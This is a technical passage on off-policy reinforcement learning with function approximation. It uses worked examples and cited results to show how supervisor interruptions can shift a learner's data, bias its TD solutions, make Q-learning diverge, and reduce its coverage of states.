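$$\bigl[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,\phi(s',a')^\top w - \phi(s,a)^\top w\,\bigr]\,\phi(s,a)$$

Averaging over the data gives $\Phi^\top D\,(r + \gamma P\Phi w - \Phi w)$, which equals $b - Aw$ with

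$$A = \Phi^\top D\,(\Phi - \gamma P\Phi), \qquad b = \Phi^\top D\,r$$

Learning can rest only where $Aw = b$. If $A$ is invertible, the solution is $w = A^{-1}b$.

Although $D$ appears in both $A$ and $b$, it drops out if the true values are representable. The true values $q$ satisfy $q = r + \gamma Pq$. Suppose that $q = \Phi w^*$ for some $w^*$. Then $r = \Phi w^* - \gamma P\Phi w^*$, and so

$$b = \Phi^\top D\,(\Phi - \gamma P\Phi)\,w^* = A w^*$$

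Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives $w = w^*$, whatever the shares in $D$.

Now suppose that no setting of the parameters is exactly right. Choose any approximation $\bar{w}$ and call its errors $e = q - \Phi\bar{w}$. The same steps give

$$w = \bar{w} + A^{-1}\Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,e$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The shares now affect how the errors combine, and if $A$ is close to having no inverse, $A^{-1}$ can make small errors very large.

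In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) analyze the case where $A$ may not be invertible. If the true values are representable, the weights that represent them always solve $Aw = b$, but other solutions may exist. Every solution gives the true values if and only if $A$ has the same rank as $\Phi$, a condition they call rank invariance. This condition always holds when the data come from the policy being learned, and they consider it mild for other data. They also assume that the data include every pair that policy would visit.

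### How far off the solution can be

With data from the policy being learned, there is a limit to the damage. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning then converges, and that its solution satisfies

$$\|\Phi w - q\|_D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi_D q - q\|_D$$

Here $\|x\|_D = \sqrt{\sum d\,x^2}$ measures error with each state weighted by its visits, and $\Pi_D q$ is the representable function closest to $q$ in that measure. The error is at most 10 times the smallest possible error when $\gamma = 0.9$, and at most 100 times when $\gamma = 0.99$.

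The proof depends on which policy generated the data. If $D$ holds the long-run visit shares of the policy being learned, another step of that policy leaves the shares unchanged, so averaging over next states can't increase an error weighted by them. Discounting then shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. If $D$ holds another policy's shares, it may give little weight to the next states. An error in those states counts for little until $P$ carries it into a state with a lot of weight, which can increase the weighted error.

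Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also consider a learner that uses complete observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets. Changing the weights then only changes which representable function is the closest fit, as in the two yards. With bootstrapping, the learner might not converge.

Even a learner that does reach the solution may end up with bad values. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, proves this with two states. From either one, the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second. The discount is 0.99, the true values are 1 and 1.05, and a single parameter $w$ multiplies the features 1 and $1.05 + \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, setting $w = 1$ is exactly right. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the best fit is still off by less than a thousandth. Kolter's formula gives these solutions:

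| Share of data from the first state | Solution $w$ for ε = 0 | Solution $w$ for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the policy's own share) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 3.68 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0.54 |

At a share of 0.71, the learned values of the two states are 3.68 and 3.86. The error grows without limit near 0.711, where $A$ passes through zero. To move the share from 0.50 to 0.71, interruptions would have to remove about 59% of the visits to the second state, which would still leave plenty of data for both states.

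The middle column shows why rank invariance can be a mild condition and still allow poor answers. With exactly representable values, the solution is wrong for at most one share, about 0.715, where $A$ is zero and any $w$ is a solution. A designer is unlikely to hit that share. With almost representable values, a range of shares around it gives poor answers. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) likewise interprets Kolter's result as showing that the error can be arbitrarily large only if the features can't represent the true values.

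Kolter found that some off-policy data are safe. An error bound similar to the on-policy one, with an extra factor for the distance from the policy's own shares, holds if computing the expected next values and refitting them never enlarges a representable function, as measured with $D$. This condition is stricter than necessary in the two-state example, where it holds only up to a share of about 0.51 although the solution at 0.60 is still good. But *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) also concludes that no general bound exists without some such restriction.

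### What the maximum changes

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that their analysis does not cover a greedy policy that changes with the values, which is the kind Q-learning uses in its target. The matrix $P$ now depends on which actions are greedy for the current $w$, so $A$ changes with $w$ and $Aw = b$ is no longer a linear equation. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the average update is zero exactly at the solutions of the projected Bellman equation. A solution is a set of values that stays the same when its targets are computed and replaced by their closest representable fit, weighted by $D$. *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning* (2026) notes that this equation may have several solutions, or none.

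*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives a one-parameter example in which each value is $w$ times a feature, so the greedy action in each state depends only on the sign of $w$. For a fixed behaviour policy, the average update as a function of $w$ is then one straight line for positive $w$ and another for negative $w$, joined at $w = 0$. Solutions are the values of $w$ where the average update is zero, and there can be one, two or none. Both slopes are averages over the training data, so changing how often the learner visits each state can add or remove solutions.

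If $Q^*$ is representable, it is always a solution, because it leaves no error at any pair, but there may be others. Mehta and Meyn construct a task with two states, two actions and two features, one of which is $Q^*$ itself, and train with a nearly greedy policy. They work with costs, so lower is better. The correct solution is $(1, 0)$, but there is a second at about $(0.01, 0.99)$, whose greedy policy costs about 6.6 from the first state instead of 2.9. In 500 runs from one starting point, which they chose for this purpose, about half approached each solution.

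The wrong solution can persist because the policy derived from it generates the data. In this example, it disappears if the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, and learning then reaches $Q^*$ from any start. The proof that $D$ drops out for a fixed policy therefore doesn't apply to Q-learning, where the data can also determine which policy's values the learner converges to. But random actions don't always help. In Mehta and Meyn's one-parameter example, they can leave no solution, while a suitable nearly greedy policy guarantees that one exists.

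*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) gives one condition that ensures the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution. It uses matrices that describe how an error changes when the learner refits its values to new targets. The condition holds if repeated multiplication by these matrices shrinks every error. Each matrix contains $D$, so a task could meet the condition without interruptions and fail it with them.

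### Large networks

A larger model could avoid the problem in the two-yards example. A large neural network can represent almost any value function, and one that takes camera images as input can distinguish yard A from yard B. With enough capacity and some data from every pair, how heavily each pair is weighted stops mattering once the network fits every target exactly. The linear analysis is still relevant because, as Wu and colleagues note, the last layer of a network is usually linear.

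Training often stops short of an exact fit, sometimes on purpose. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, is enough to make the learned values depend on the visit shares again. In the two yards with the extra feature, adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss gives an estimate for carrying in A of 0.88 without interruptions and 0.85 with them. This difference is too small to stop the robot from carrying there. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* proves that the penalty also has the benefit of keeping the error of the TD solution bounded, unlike in Kolter's example.

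Santos and colleagues tested capacity more directly. They trained a deep Q-network and a more cautious variant on fixed datasets from six small environments, with networks large enough to represent the optimal values. In one set of runs, the data included every state-action pair at least once, which helped the deep Q-network considerably. Even so, both methods earned less reward the further the data were from what an optimal policy would produce. They hypothesize that such data hinder the spread of value estimates from state to state. Some of their datasets also came from policies that deliberately preferred bad actions, a larger shift than most supervisors would cause.

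Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, cautions against taking two necessary assumptions for granted with neural networks: that the network can represent the true values and that the solution is unique. A target network, a periodically updated copy of the learner that supplies the targets, guarantees neither. Being able to represent the true values also doesn't guarantee that learning reaches them. Wu and colleagues show that TD learning can diverge even when the feature vectors of all state-action pairs are linearly independent, which is enough to represent any values. They can guarantee convergence if the vectors are orthogonal, in which case an update at one pair leaves the values of all the others unchanged, as in a table.

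## Can interruptions make an off-policy learner diverge?

Interruptions can make an off-policy learner diverge, even with only two states and one shared parameter. In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a two-state example in which linear TD learning diverges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to build intuition for the problem. A small change to the example makes interruptions the cause of the divergence.

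### Two states, one parameter

In state 1 the agent has a single action, "go", which leads to state 2. In state 2, "continue" ends the episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent in state 2. A supervisor may interrupt the agent in state 2 by forcing "return", which ends the episode. All rewards are 0, so all true values are 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The learner computes the value of going as $w$ and the value of continuing as $2w$. Returning has a parameter of its own, which already has the correct value, 0. Suppose that $w$ starts above 0, as it might after a random initialisation. Continuing then looks better than returning, so the base policy continues, and Q-learning uses $2w$ as the value of being in state 2. (From a start below 0 the maximum would pick the 0 for returning, and $w$ would go back to 0.)

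Two kinds of update change $w$:

- **Going.** The target is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$ and the estimate is $w$, so the error is $+0.8w$.
- **Continuing.** The episode goes on with probability 0.9, so the average target is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2w = 1.62w$. The estimate is $2w$ and the error is $-0.38w$. The TD rule multiplies the error by the feature, which is 2 here, and this gives $-0.76w$.

Each episode contains one update for going and, on average, $n$ updates for continuing. Whenever the agent is in state 2, it continues with probability $1-\theta$, and after that it is in state 2 again with probability 0.9. So $n = (1-\theta)(1+0.9n)$, or

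$$n = \frac{1-\theta}{1-0.9\,(1-\theta)}$$

For a small learning rate $\alpha$, the expected change in $w$ over an episode is

$$\alpha\, w\,(0.8 - 0.76\,n)$$

Without interruptions, $n$ is 10, the bracket is $-6.8$, and $w$ shrinks towards 0. At $\theta = 0.5$, $n$ is 0.91, the bracket is $+0.11$, and $w$ grows. The bracket changes sign at about $\theta = 0.46$. Above that value, a larger $w$ raises the targets, which raise $w$ further. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $w$ doubles about every 64 episodes at $\theta = 0.5$ and about every 10 episodes at $\theta = 0.9$.

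This happens because the learner uses an estimate more often than it corrects it. As van Hasselt and colleagues explain, bootstrapping is safe when the agent updates the values it bootstraps from as often as it uses them. Here the value $2w$ enters a target $1+0.9n$ times per episode, but the learner updates it only $n$ times, which is $1-\theta$ times as often, or half as often at $\theta = 0.5$. The effect depends on where the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor instead kept the agent from going in some of the episodes, every "go" would still be followed by ten updates for continuing, and $w$ would still shrink, but more slowly.

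The learner can represent all the true values exactly, with $w = 0$. This is also the only solution of the linear equation $Aw = b$ at every $\theta$ except the threshold. The visit shares don't affect this solution, but they determine whether the learner moves towards it or away from it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, which proves convergence for a table, $\theta$ rises towards 1 during learning. Any such schedule eventually takes $\theta$ past 0.46 for this learner. The theorem also requires learning rates that add up to infinity, so the falling rates slow the growth of $w$ but don't stop it. A designer who applied these conditions to this learner would therefore make it diverge, even though they guarantee convergence for a table.

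### What each part of the triad contributes

Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. In the example, removing any one of its three parts stops the growth.

With a table, the value of continuing has its own entry. Its average target is 0.81 times its current value, so it shrinks to 0 as long as the agent still continues occasionally, and the value of going then shrinks to 0 too. Without bootstrapping, the learner uses complete observed returns, which are all 0, and the expected change is $-\alpha w(1+4n)$, which is negative at any $\theta$. With data from the policy being learned, $\theta$ is 0 and the expected change is $-6.8\,\alpha w$.

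There is another way to make the data and the policy match, which is to learn about the interrupted policy. Ordinary Sarsa does that. At $\theta = 0.5$ its average target is $0.9w$ for going and $0.81w$ for continuing, and the expected change is about $-2.26\,\alpha w$. So the method that fails Orseau and Armstrong's definition in a table is stable here, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, which pass it, diverge. Taking the interruption out of the target is what creates the mismatch with the data. (Sarsa also ends up with the right values here, but only because every reward is 0.)

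Baird had published a larger counterexample in 1995, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. Five outer states lead to one inner state, where the agent stays. The rewards are again 0. The value of outer state $i$ is $w_0 + 2w_i$ and that of the inner state is $2w_0 + w_6$, so the seven parameters can represent any values for the six states. The learner updates all six states equally often. If the inner state's value is too high, five updates raise the shared parameter $w_0$ for every one that lowers it, and with a discount close to 1 the parameters grow without bound.

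Even coverage of the states does not prevent divergence, since no state is rare in Baird's data. An agent that followed the policy being learned would spend nearly all its time in the inner state and would correct that state's value far more often. The survey contrasts Baird's example with TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, which also bootstrapped with function approximation but learned the values of the same policy that played its training games.

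### Do target networks prevent it?

The standard reply is that deep Q-learning takes its targets from a target network, a copy that changes only occasionally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the main approach to keeping such learners stable. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the usual argument that with a single network, every update moves the targets along with the predictions, while a separate copy holds the targets fixed until the copy is next updated.

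In the two-state example, let $\bar w$ be the frozen copy. The average targets are then $1.8\bar w$ for going and $1.62\bar w$ for continuing, and they stay put while the learner fits $w$ to them. If it trains until the fit is as good as possible, it minimises

$$(1.8\bar w - w)^2 + n\,(1.62\bar w - 2w)^2$$

which gives

$$w = \frac{1.8 + 3.24\,n}{1 + 4n}\;\bar w$$

The copy then takes this value and the process repeats.

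| θ | Updates for continuing per episode, $n$ | Expected change in $w$ per episode, divided by α | Factor on $w$ per full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6.8w | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | −0.95w | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | +0.11w | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | +0.72w | 1.50 |

The factor exceeds 1 exactly when $0.8 > 0.76n$, so the threshold hasn't moved. Stopping the refit early doesn't help either, because with small steps $w$ moves only part of the way from $\bar w$ to the best fit, and the factor then lies between 1 and the one in the table. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that in the original example, too, a target network slows the divergence by the copying period but does not prevent it. Kang has a version in which 99% of the data come from the first state, and refitting to frozen targets doesn't prevent divergence there either.

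With more parameters, the answer can change. Wu and colleagues show that the two methods solve the same equation $Aw = b$ and differ only in what multiplies the remaining error. With $C = \Phi^\top D\,\Phi$, and assuming $C$ has an inverse, the average steps are

$$\text{ordinary TD:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(b - Aw) \qquad\qquad \text{full refit:}\quad w \leftarrow w + C^{-1}(b - Aw)$$

In the two-state example, $C$ is the positive number $1+4n$, so dividing by it can't change the sign of $A$. With several parameters, $C^{-1}$ is a matrix, which can turn a growing direction into a shrinking one, or the reverse. Wu and colleagues construct cases where refitting converges and ordinary TD does not, and cases where the opposite happens. Making a finite number of updates per target gives something between TD and refitting. If TD is stable, any fixed number of updates per target also works,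 provided the learning rate is small enough. But Wu and colleagues warn that when features are linearly dependent, making more updates per target without reducing the learning rate can cause divergence.

Whether a target network prevents divergence also depends on the learning rates. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, find that if the rates decay as the tabular theorem requires, the interval between target updates has no effect on stability, so TD with a target network diverges wherever ordinary TD does. If the rates don't go to zero, which is what practitioners mostly use, TD with a target network can converge where ordinary TD cannot, even with a nonlinear model, given a suitable regularisation term and a well-chosen update interval.

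Fellows and colleagues also use a condition for stability in the linear case that a designer could try to check. For every setting of the parameters, the root mean square of the values one step ahead, times $\gamma$, must be smaller than the root mean square of the values in the data. The two-state learner meets this condition up to a $\theta$ of about 0.28 but remains stable up to 0.46, so the condition excludes some values of $\theta$ at which the learner is stable.

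A large enough penalty on the size of the parameter makes the example converge. Adding $\eta w^2$ to the loss for each refit changes the denominator to $1+4n+\eta$. At $\theta = 0.5$, any $\eta$ above 0.11 brings the factor below 1, and as $\theta$ approaches 1 this threshold approaches 0.8. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* proves a general result of this kind for linear Q-learning, including with behaviour policies that change during training, by combining such a penalty with a slowly moving target network and two limits on the size of the parameters. The penalty adds no error in the example, where the true values are 0, but in a task with rewards, such as the two yards, the designer accepts some error in return for convergence.

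### Gradient temporal-difference methods

Another remedy changes the direction of the update. The TD rule treats its target as fixed even though the target depends on $w$, so in general the rule doesn't descend any loss function and can keep moving $w$ in a harmful direction.

Baird proposed using gradient descent to minimize the average squared difference between estimate and target, taking into account that the target also depends on $w$. These residual gradient methods converge, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that they generally converge to a different solution. When the next state is random, the squared difference on a single transition also includes the noise in the target, and the method sacrifices accuracy to reduce that noise.

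Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced from 2008 on, keep the TD solution and change only the route to it. They descend

$$J(w) = (b - Aw)^\top C^{-1} (b - Aw)$$

This is the squared distance between the learned values and the closest representable fit to their own targets, with errors weighted by $D$. It is zero exactly where $Aw = b$. The downhill step is proportional to $A^\top C^{-1}(b - Aw)$. To avoid inverting a matrix, the learner keeps a second set of weights $h$ that estimates $C^{-1}(b-Aw)$. With $\delta$ for the TD error, $\phi$ for the features of the current pair and $\phi'$ for those of the next, each transition changes the two sets by

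$$\Delta h = \beta\,(\delta - \phi^\top h)\,\phi, \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')\,(\phi^\top h)$$

where $\beta$ is a second learning rate.

With one parameter, the average step is $-\alpha A^2 w / C$. Because $A$ is squared, $w$ shrinks on both sides of the threshold, whatever the sign of $A$. Per episode, the change is about $-1.13\,\alpha w$ without interruptions and $-0.0026\,\alpha w$ at $\theta = 0.5$, which is some 440 times slower. At the threshold, $A$ is 0 and $w$ doesn't change. At $\theta = 0.9$ the change is larger again, at $-0.36\,\alpha w$.

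This result concerns averages, so single updates can still move the parameters in the wrong direction. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, prove that if the updates behave well on average, the parameters stay bounded, even when the data come from one continuing run rather than independent samples. They assume the process generating the data has fixed long-run frequencies, which fits a constant interruption probability better than one that keeps rising.

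A stable learner can still learn the wrong values. The matrix $D$ appears in $A$, $b$ and $C$, so the learner gives most weight to errors in the states it visits most. In Kolter's two-state example, a gradient method would converge reliably to the same bad solutions. Van Hasselt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that researchers had mostly not extended gradient methods to nonlinear models, and that practitioners had not widely adopted them.

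### How often do deep learners diverge?

The examples so far are tiny and designed to fail. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the triad causes problems in practice, using variants of the deep Q-network (DQN) on 57 Atari games. They varied the bootstrap target, the number of reward steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the network size, and how strongly replay favoured transitions with large errors. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times per game, for about 20 million frames.

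They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set the discount to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They called an estimate beyond 100 "soft divergence". No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common:

- Plain Q-learning, without a target network, soft-diverged in 61% of runs. The figure was 94% when it bootstrapped after one step and 21% when it waited for ten.
- A variant that chose the next action with the target network but took its value from the learning network soft-diverged in 33% of runs. Double Q-learning, which chooses with the learning network and takes the value from the target network, did so in about 10%.
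- Going from uniform replay to the strongest prioritisation raised the rate from 52% to 77% for Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

The last comparison is the most relevant to interruptions, because prioritised replay changes the mix of states in the updates without changing the form of the target. It differs from a supervisor in how it changes that mix. Prioritised replay selects transitions on which the learner is currently wrong, whereas a supervisor removes the transitions that would have followed the interruption, regardless of the learner's error on them.

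Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. With Q-learning, however, 67% of runs with larger networks diverged, compared with 53% for small ones, although the larger networks also played better. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The values in the two-state example can also grow very large before settling at 0 if the learner has a second adjustable parameter $u$ and computes them as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. Runs with unrealistic values tended to score worse, but some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the order of the actions was roughly right.

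Those networks date from 2018. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 training runs on simulated walking and running robots. The learners, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, train a value network off-policy from replayed data, using their standard target networks, while a separate network chooses the actions. Nobody interrupted these agents. The runs are a deliberate stress test, with value networks 2,048 units wide, none of the usual normalisation, and up to 16 updates per environment step. The software stopped a run when its loss or values exploded.

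At four updates per step, Soft Actor-Critic hit that limit within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant, but in none of 40 runs on three other robots. Runs that differed only in random seed ended differently. These counts understate the instability, because 30 of the 33 Walker2d runs that did not hit the limit had values still climbing at the end.

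At 16 updates per step on Walker2d, all 10 runs with large networks and large batches exploded. None of the 24 runs with smaller batches and networks of an ordinary size, 256 units wide, exploded, although they lasted only 40,000 steps. Bu and colleagues conclude that the explosions come with scaling up the networks and batches. This matters because many recent methods scale up their value networks, usually adding normalisation to keep them stable.

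Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, prevented the explosions on Walker2d at four updates per step. In Bu and colleagues' 32 pairs of runs with matching seeds, 17 of the plain networks exploded and none of the normalised ones did. In the 15 pairs where neither network exploded, however, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

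## What does a learner know about states it was kept from reaching?

If an agent makes 20 runs down the four-room corridor at an interruption probability of 0.9, there is a 12% chance that the supervisor stops it in room 2 every time. In that case, the log contains no move right out of room 2 and nothing about rooms 3 and 4. Q-learning still needs a value for that move, because the target for moving from room 1 to room 2 takes the maximum over all the actions available in room 2. The learner therefore uses whatever value its table or network gives for the untried move.

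Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. It comes from a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit, and they trace it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

If the data don't include a state-action pair, its estimate depends on similar pairs and on how the model generalises, and it can be arbitrarily bad. In the 20 stopped runs, every move right starts in room 1. The target for these moves is 0.9 times the estimate for moving right from room 2, as long as that estimate is above 0, the value of stopping. The true value of moving right from room 2 is 0.81, but three learners with the same data and update rule can estimate it very differently. A table leaves the estimate at its initial value. If both rooms share one parameter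 $w$, the target is $0.9w$ and $w$ shrinks to 0. If the value of moving right is $w$ times the room number, the target is $1.8w$ and a positive $w$ grows without bound.

Model bias appears when outcomes are random and there is little data. Suppose that moving right out of room 4 leads with equal probability to an exit with a reward of 2 or to one with no reward. If three runs make this move and two of them reach the rewarded exit, the value estimated from the data is 1.33 instead of 1.

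Training mismatch can occur even when there is enough data everywhere, because errors in rooms 1 and 2 count for more than errors in rooms 3 and 4. The learner compromises between errors as it did in the two yards. A table avoids this problem but not the other two.

Extrapolation errors can make a value estimate too high or too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that maximisation turns them into a persistent overestimate. If two untried actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and averages 0.5.

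### A table trained on a finite batch

The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a learner that instead replays a fixed batch of transitions forever converges to the optimal values of a different environment, the one that the batch implies. In that environment, the probability of moving to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $p_B(s' \mid s,a)$, is the share of the batch's examples of that pair that ended in $s'$. If the batch contains no example of a pair, that pair leads to an added terminal state, and the reward is the pair's initial table entry.

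With the 20 stopped runs, moving right from room 2 therefore keeps its initial value however many times the learner replays the batch. If the designer filled the table with zeros, moving right from room 1 also ends up at 0, and the learner has no reason to prefer it. If every entry started at 1, the learner ends up valuing moving right at 1 in room 2 and 0.9 in room 1, above the true values of 0.81 and 0.729.

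For any fixed policy, the error $\varepsilon = Q^\pi - Q^\pi_B$ obeys an equation much like the one for the values themselves:

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bigl[p(s' \mid s,a) - p_B(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]\bigl[r + \gamma V_B^\pi(s')\bigr] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar\varepsilon(s')$$

Here $V_B^\pi(s')$ and $\bar\varepsilon(s')$ are the batch value and the error at $s'$, averaged over the policy's actions there. The first sum is the new error from wrong transition probabilities, and the second is the discounted error from later states. In the example with two exits, the overestimate of 0.33 in room 4 becomes 0.30 in room 3, 0.27 in room 2 and 0.24 in room 1.

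The same equation gives a more favourable result for deterministic environments, where one example of a transition is enough to get its probability right. In the original corridor, a table can learn all the exact values for moving right even if 19 of 20 runs are stopped, because it needs only one complete run.

### How rare the far end becomes

Suppose a supervisor interrupts the agent with probability $\theta$ at each of $L$ successive steps, and an interruption ends the run. An agent that always tries to go forward then reaches the far end with probability $(1-\theta)^L$. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, this is 1 in 1,024, so there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 runs reaches the far end.

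Orseau and Armstrong's theorem has $\theta$ rising towards 1. Besides the schedule based on visits to each state, Orseau and Armstrong give one that depends only on the time step, with $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$ and exploration $\varepsilon_t = c/\log t$. With $c' = 1$, $\theta$ is about 0.93 at step one million, and the chance of passing five such steps in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\log 10^6}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{13.8^5} \approx \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

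Even if a new attempt began at every step from 100,000 to one million, only two or three would be likely to succeed.

The theorem still holds. The chance of reaching any state and trying any action there within a fixed number of steps is at least a constant times some power of $1/\log t$. Any such power eventually exceeds $1/t$, because logarithms grow more slowly than any power of $t$. The fifth power does so after about 330,000 steps. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so the learner visits each state-action pair infinitely often.

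| Interruption probability θ | Average runs per complete passage, L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 − 1/log t at t = one million | 13.8 | about 500,000 | about 250 billion |

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* points out that limits of this kind, which fix the problem size while the data grow, generally give little guidance on how much data a learner needs. Bounds for finite data usually depend on the state-action pair visited least often. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) also gives a bound based on the cover time, which is the time the agent takes to visit every pair. With ten interruptible steps at $\theta = 0.5$, visiting every pair takes at least 1,024 runs on average.

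These bounds can also require more coverage than necessary. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes that they become vacuous if the behaviour policy leaves out a single state-action pair, even one whose action is clearly bad. A learner may not need data on an action that the policy to be learned never takes.

### Coverage ratios

A better measure compares the data with the policy to be learned. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ of a run, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the corresponding probability in the data. The coverage ratio, or concentrability coefficient, is

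$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

A coverage ratio of 1 means the data match the policy, and an infinite ratio means the data lack something the policy would do. The uninterrupted policy always reaches the end of the corridor, and the interrupted agent reaches it with probability $(1-\theta)^L$, so the ratio is $(1-\theta)^{-L}$. The table above therefore also lists coverage ratios.

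Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a short argument that even a tabular learner needs about $C$ samples. They compare two environments that are identical except for the reward in the state where the ratio is largest. That reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The learner can tell them apart only from a visit to that state, and the first visit takes at least $C$ samples on average.

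For a learner with shared parameters, the ratio converts error on the data into error on the policy's own path. If $e(s,a)$ is the error at each pair, then at any step

$$\sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi\, e^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi}{\mu_h}\,\mu_h\, e^2 \;\le\; C \sum_{s,a} \mu_h\, e^2$$

If $C$ is 1,024, a learner with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data could thus have one of 0.32 on the uninterrupted path. All of the error may be at the end of the corridor, where it barely affects the training loss.

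Most results of this kind concern offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly refits the values to new targets. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with $C$, run length and the inverse of the permitted error, and only logarithmically with the number of candidate value functions. It does not depend on the number of states, but $C$ must hold for every policy. The set of candidate functions must also be complete, meaning that the average targets computed from any candidate must themselves form a candidate.

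Completeness is a stronger requirement than being able to represent the true values. In the two-state example of divergence, the candidates were the pairs $(w, 2w)$, which include the true values $(0, 0)$. When $w$ was positive, the targets were $(1.8w, 1.62w)$, which no value of the parameter can reproduce.

### Why representable values and coverage are not enough

Researchers long suspected that a learner needs completeness, or something like it. To prove this, they had to find tasks on which every algorithm fails without an enormous amount of data. These proofs cover the worst case, and a typical task that meets the same assumptions may be much easier.

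In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the values of every policy are linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. These assumptions would be more than enough for ordinary regression, with a single step and no bootstrapping. But over $H$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

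Their task has $H$ levels, each with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. One action leads to the special state of the next level, and the other leads from an ordinary state to the ordinary state in the same column of the next level. The data contain actions from all the ordinary states but none from the special ones. The features make the value of each special state $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of the first action in an ordinary state on the same level. The learner can work out this factor, but applying it also multiplies the learner's estimation error. The larger error then enters the targets one level up, where it is multiplied again.

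With $d = 8$ the factor is 2 per level, or 1,024 over ten levels. The value of the first special state is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the average reward in the ordinary states at the last level is 0 or 1/1,024. Each reward is +1 or −1, so telling the two cases apart takes on the order of a million samples.

An interrupted agent could produce such data if it started in an ordinary state, moved at random and had to stop whenever it entered a special state. Its data would cover the features but leave out the special states, so the coverage ratio would be infinite. In this task, one uninterrupted action in a special state before the last level would show which case the agent is in, because the reward there is always positive in one case and always 0 in the other. The example therefore applies best to a constraint that always stops the agent in special states. Orseau and Armstrong rule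 out such a constraint by keeping $\theta$ below 1.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning can require many samples even when the data cover the states that policies reach. In its task, for every policy, the coverage ratio is at most 16 and one of just two candidate functions gives the true values. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and there can be arbitrarily many states.

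The agent's only real choice is its first action. Action 1 has a known value. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of a huge set of intermediate states. From there, the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability $\alpha$ and a worthless one otherwise. Action 2 is better than action 1 if $\alpha$ is 1/2 and worse if it is 1/4. But the data come from the whole set, including states outside the subset. No policy can reach those states, and they lead either to the worthless state or to a state missing from the data.

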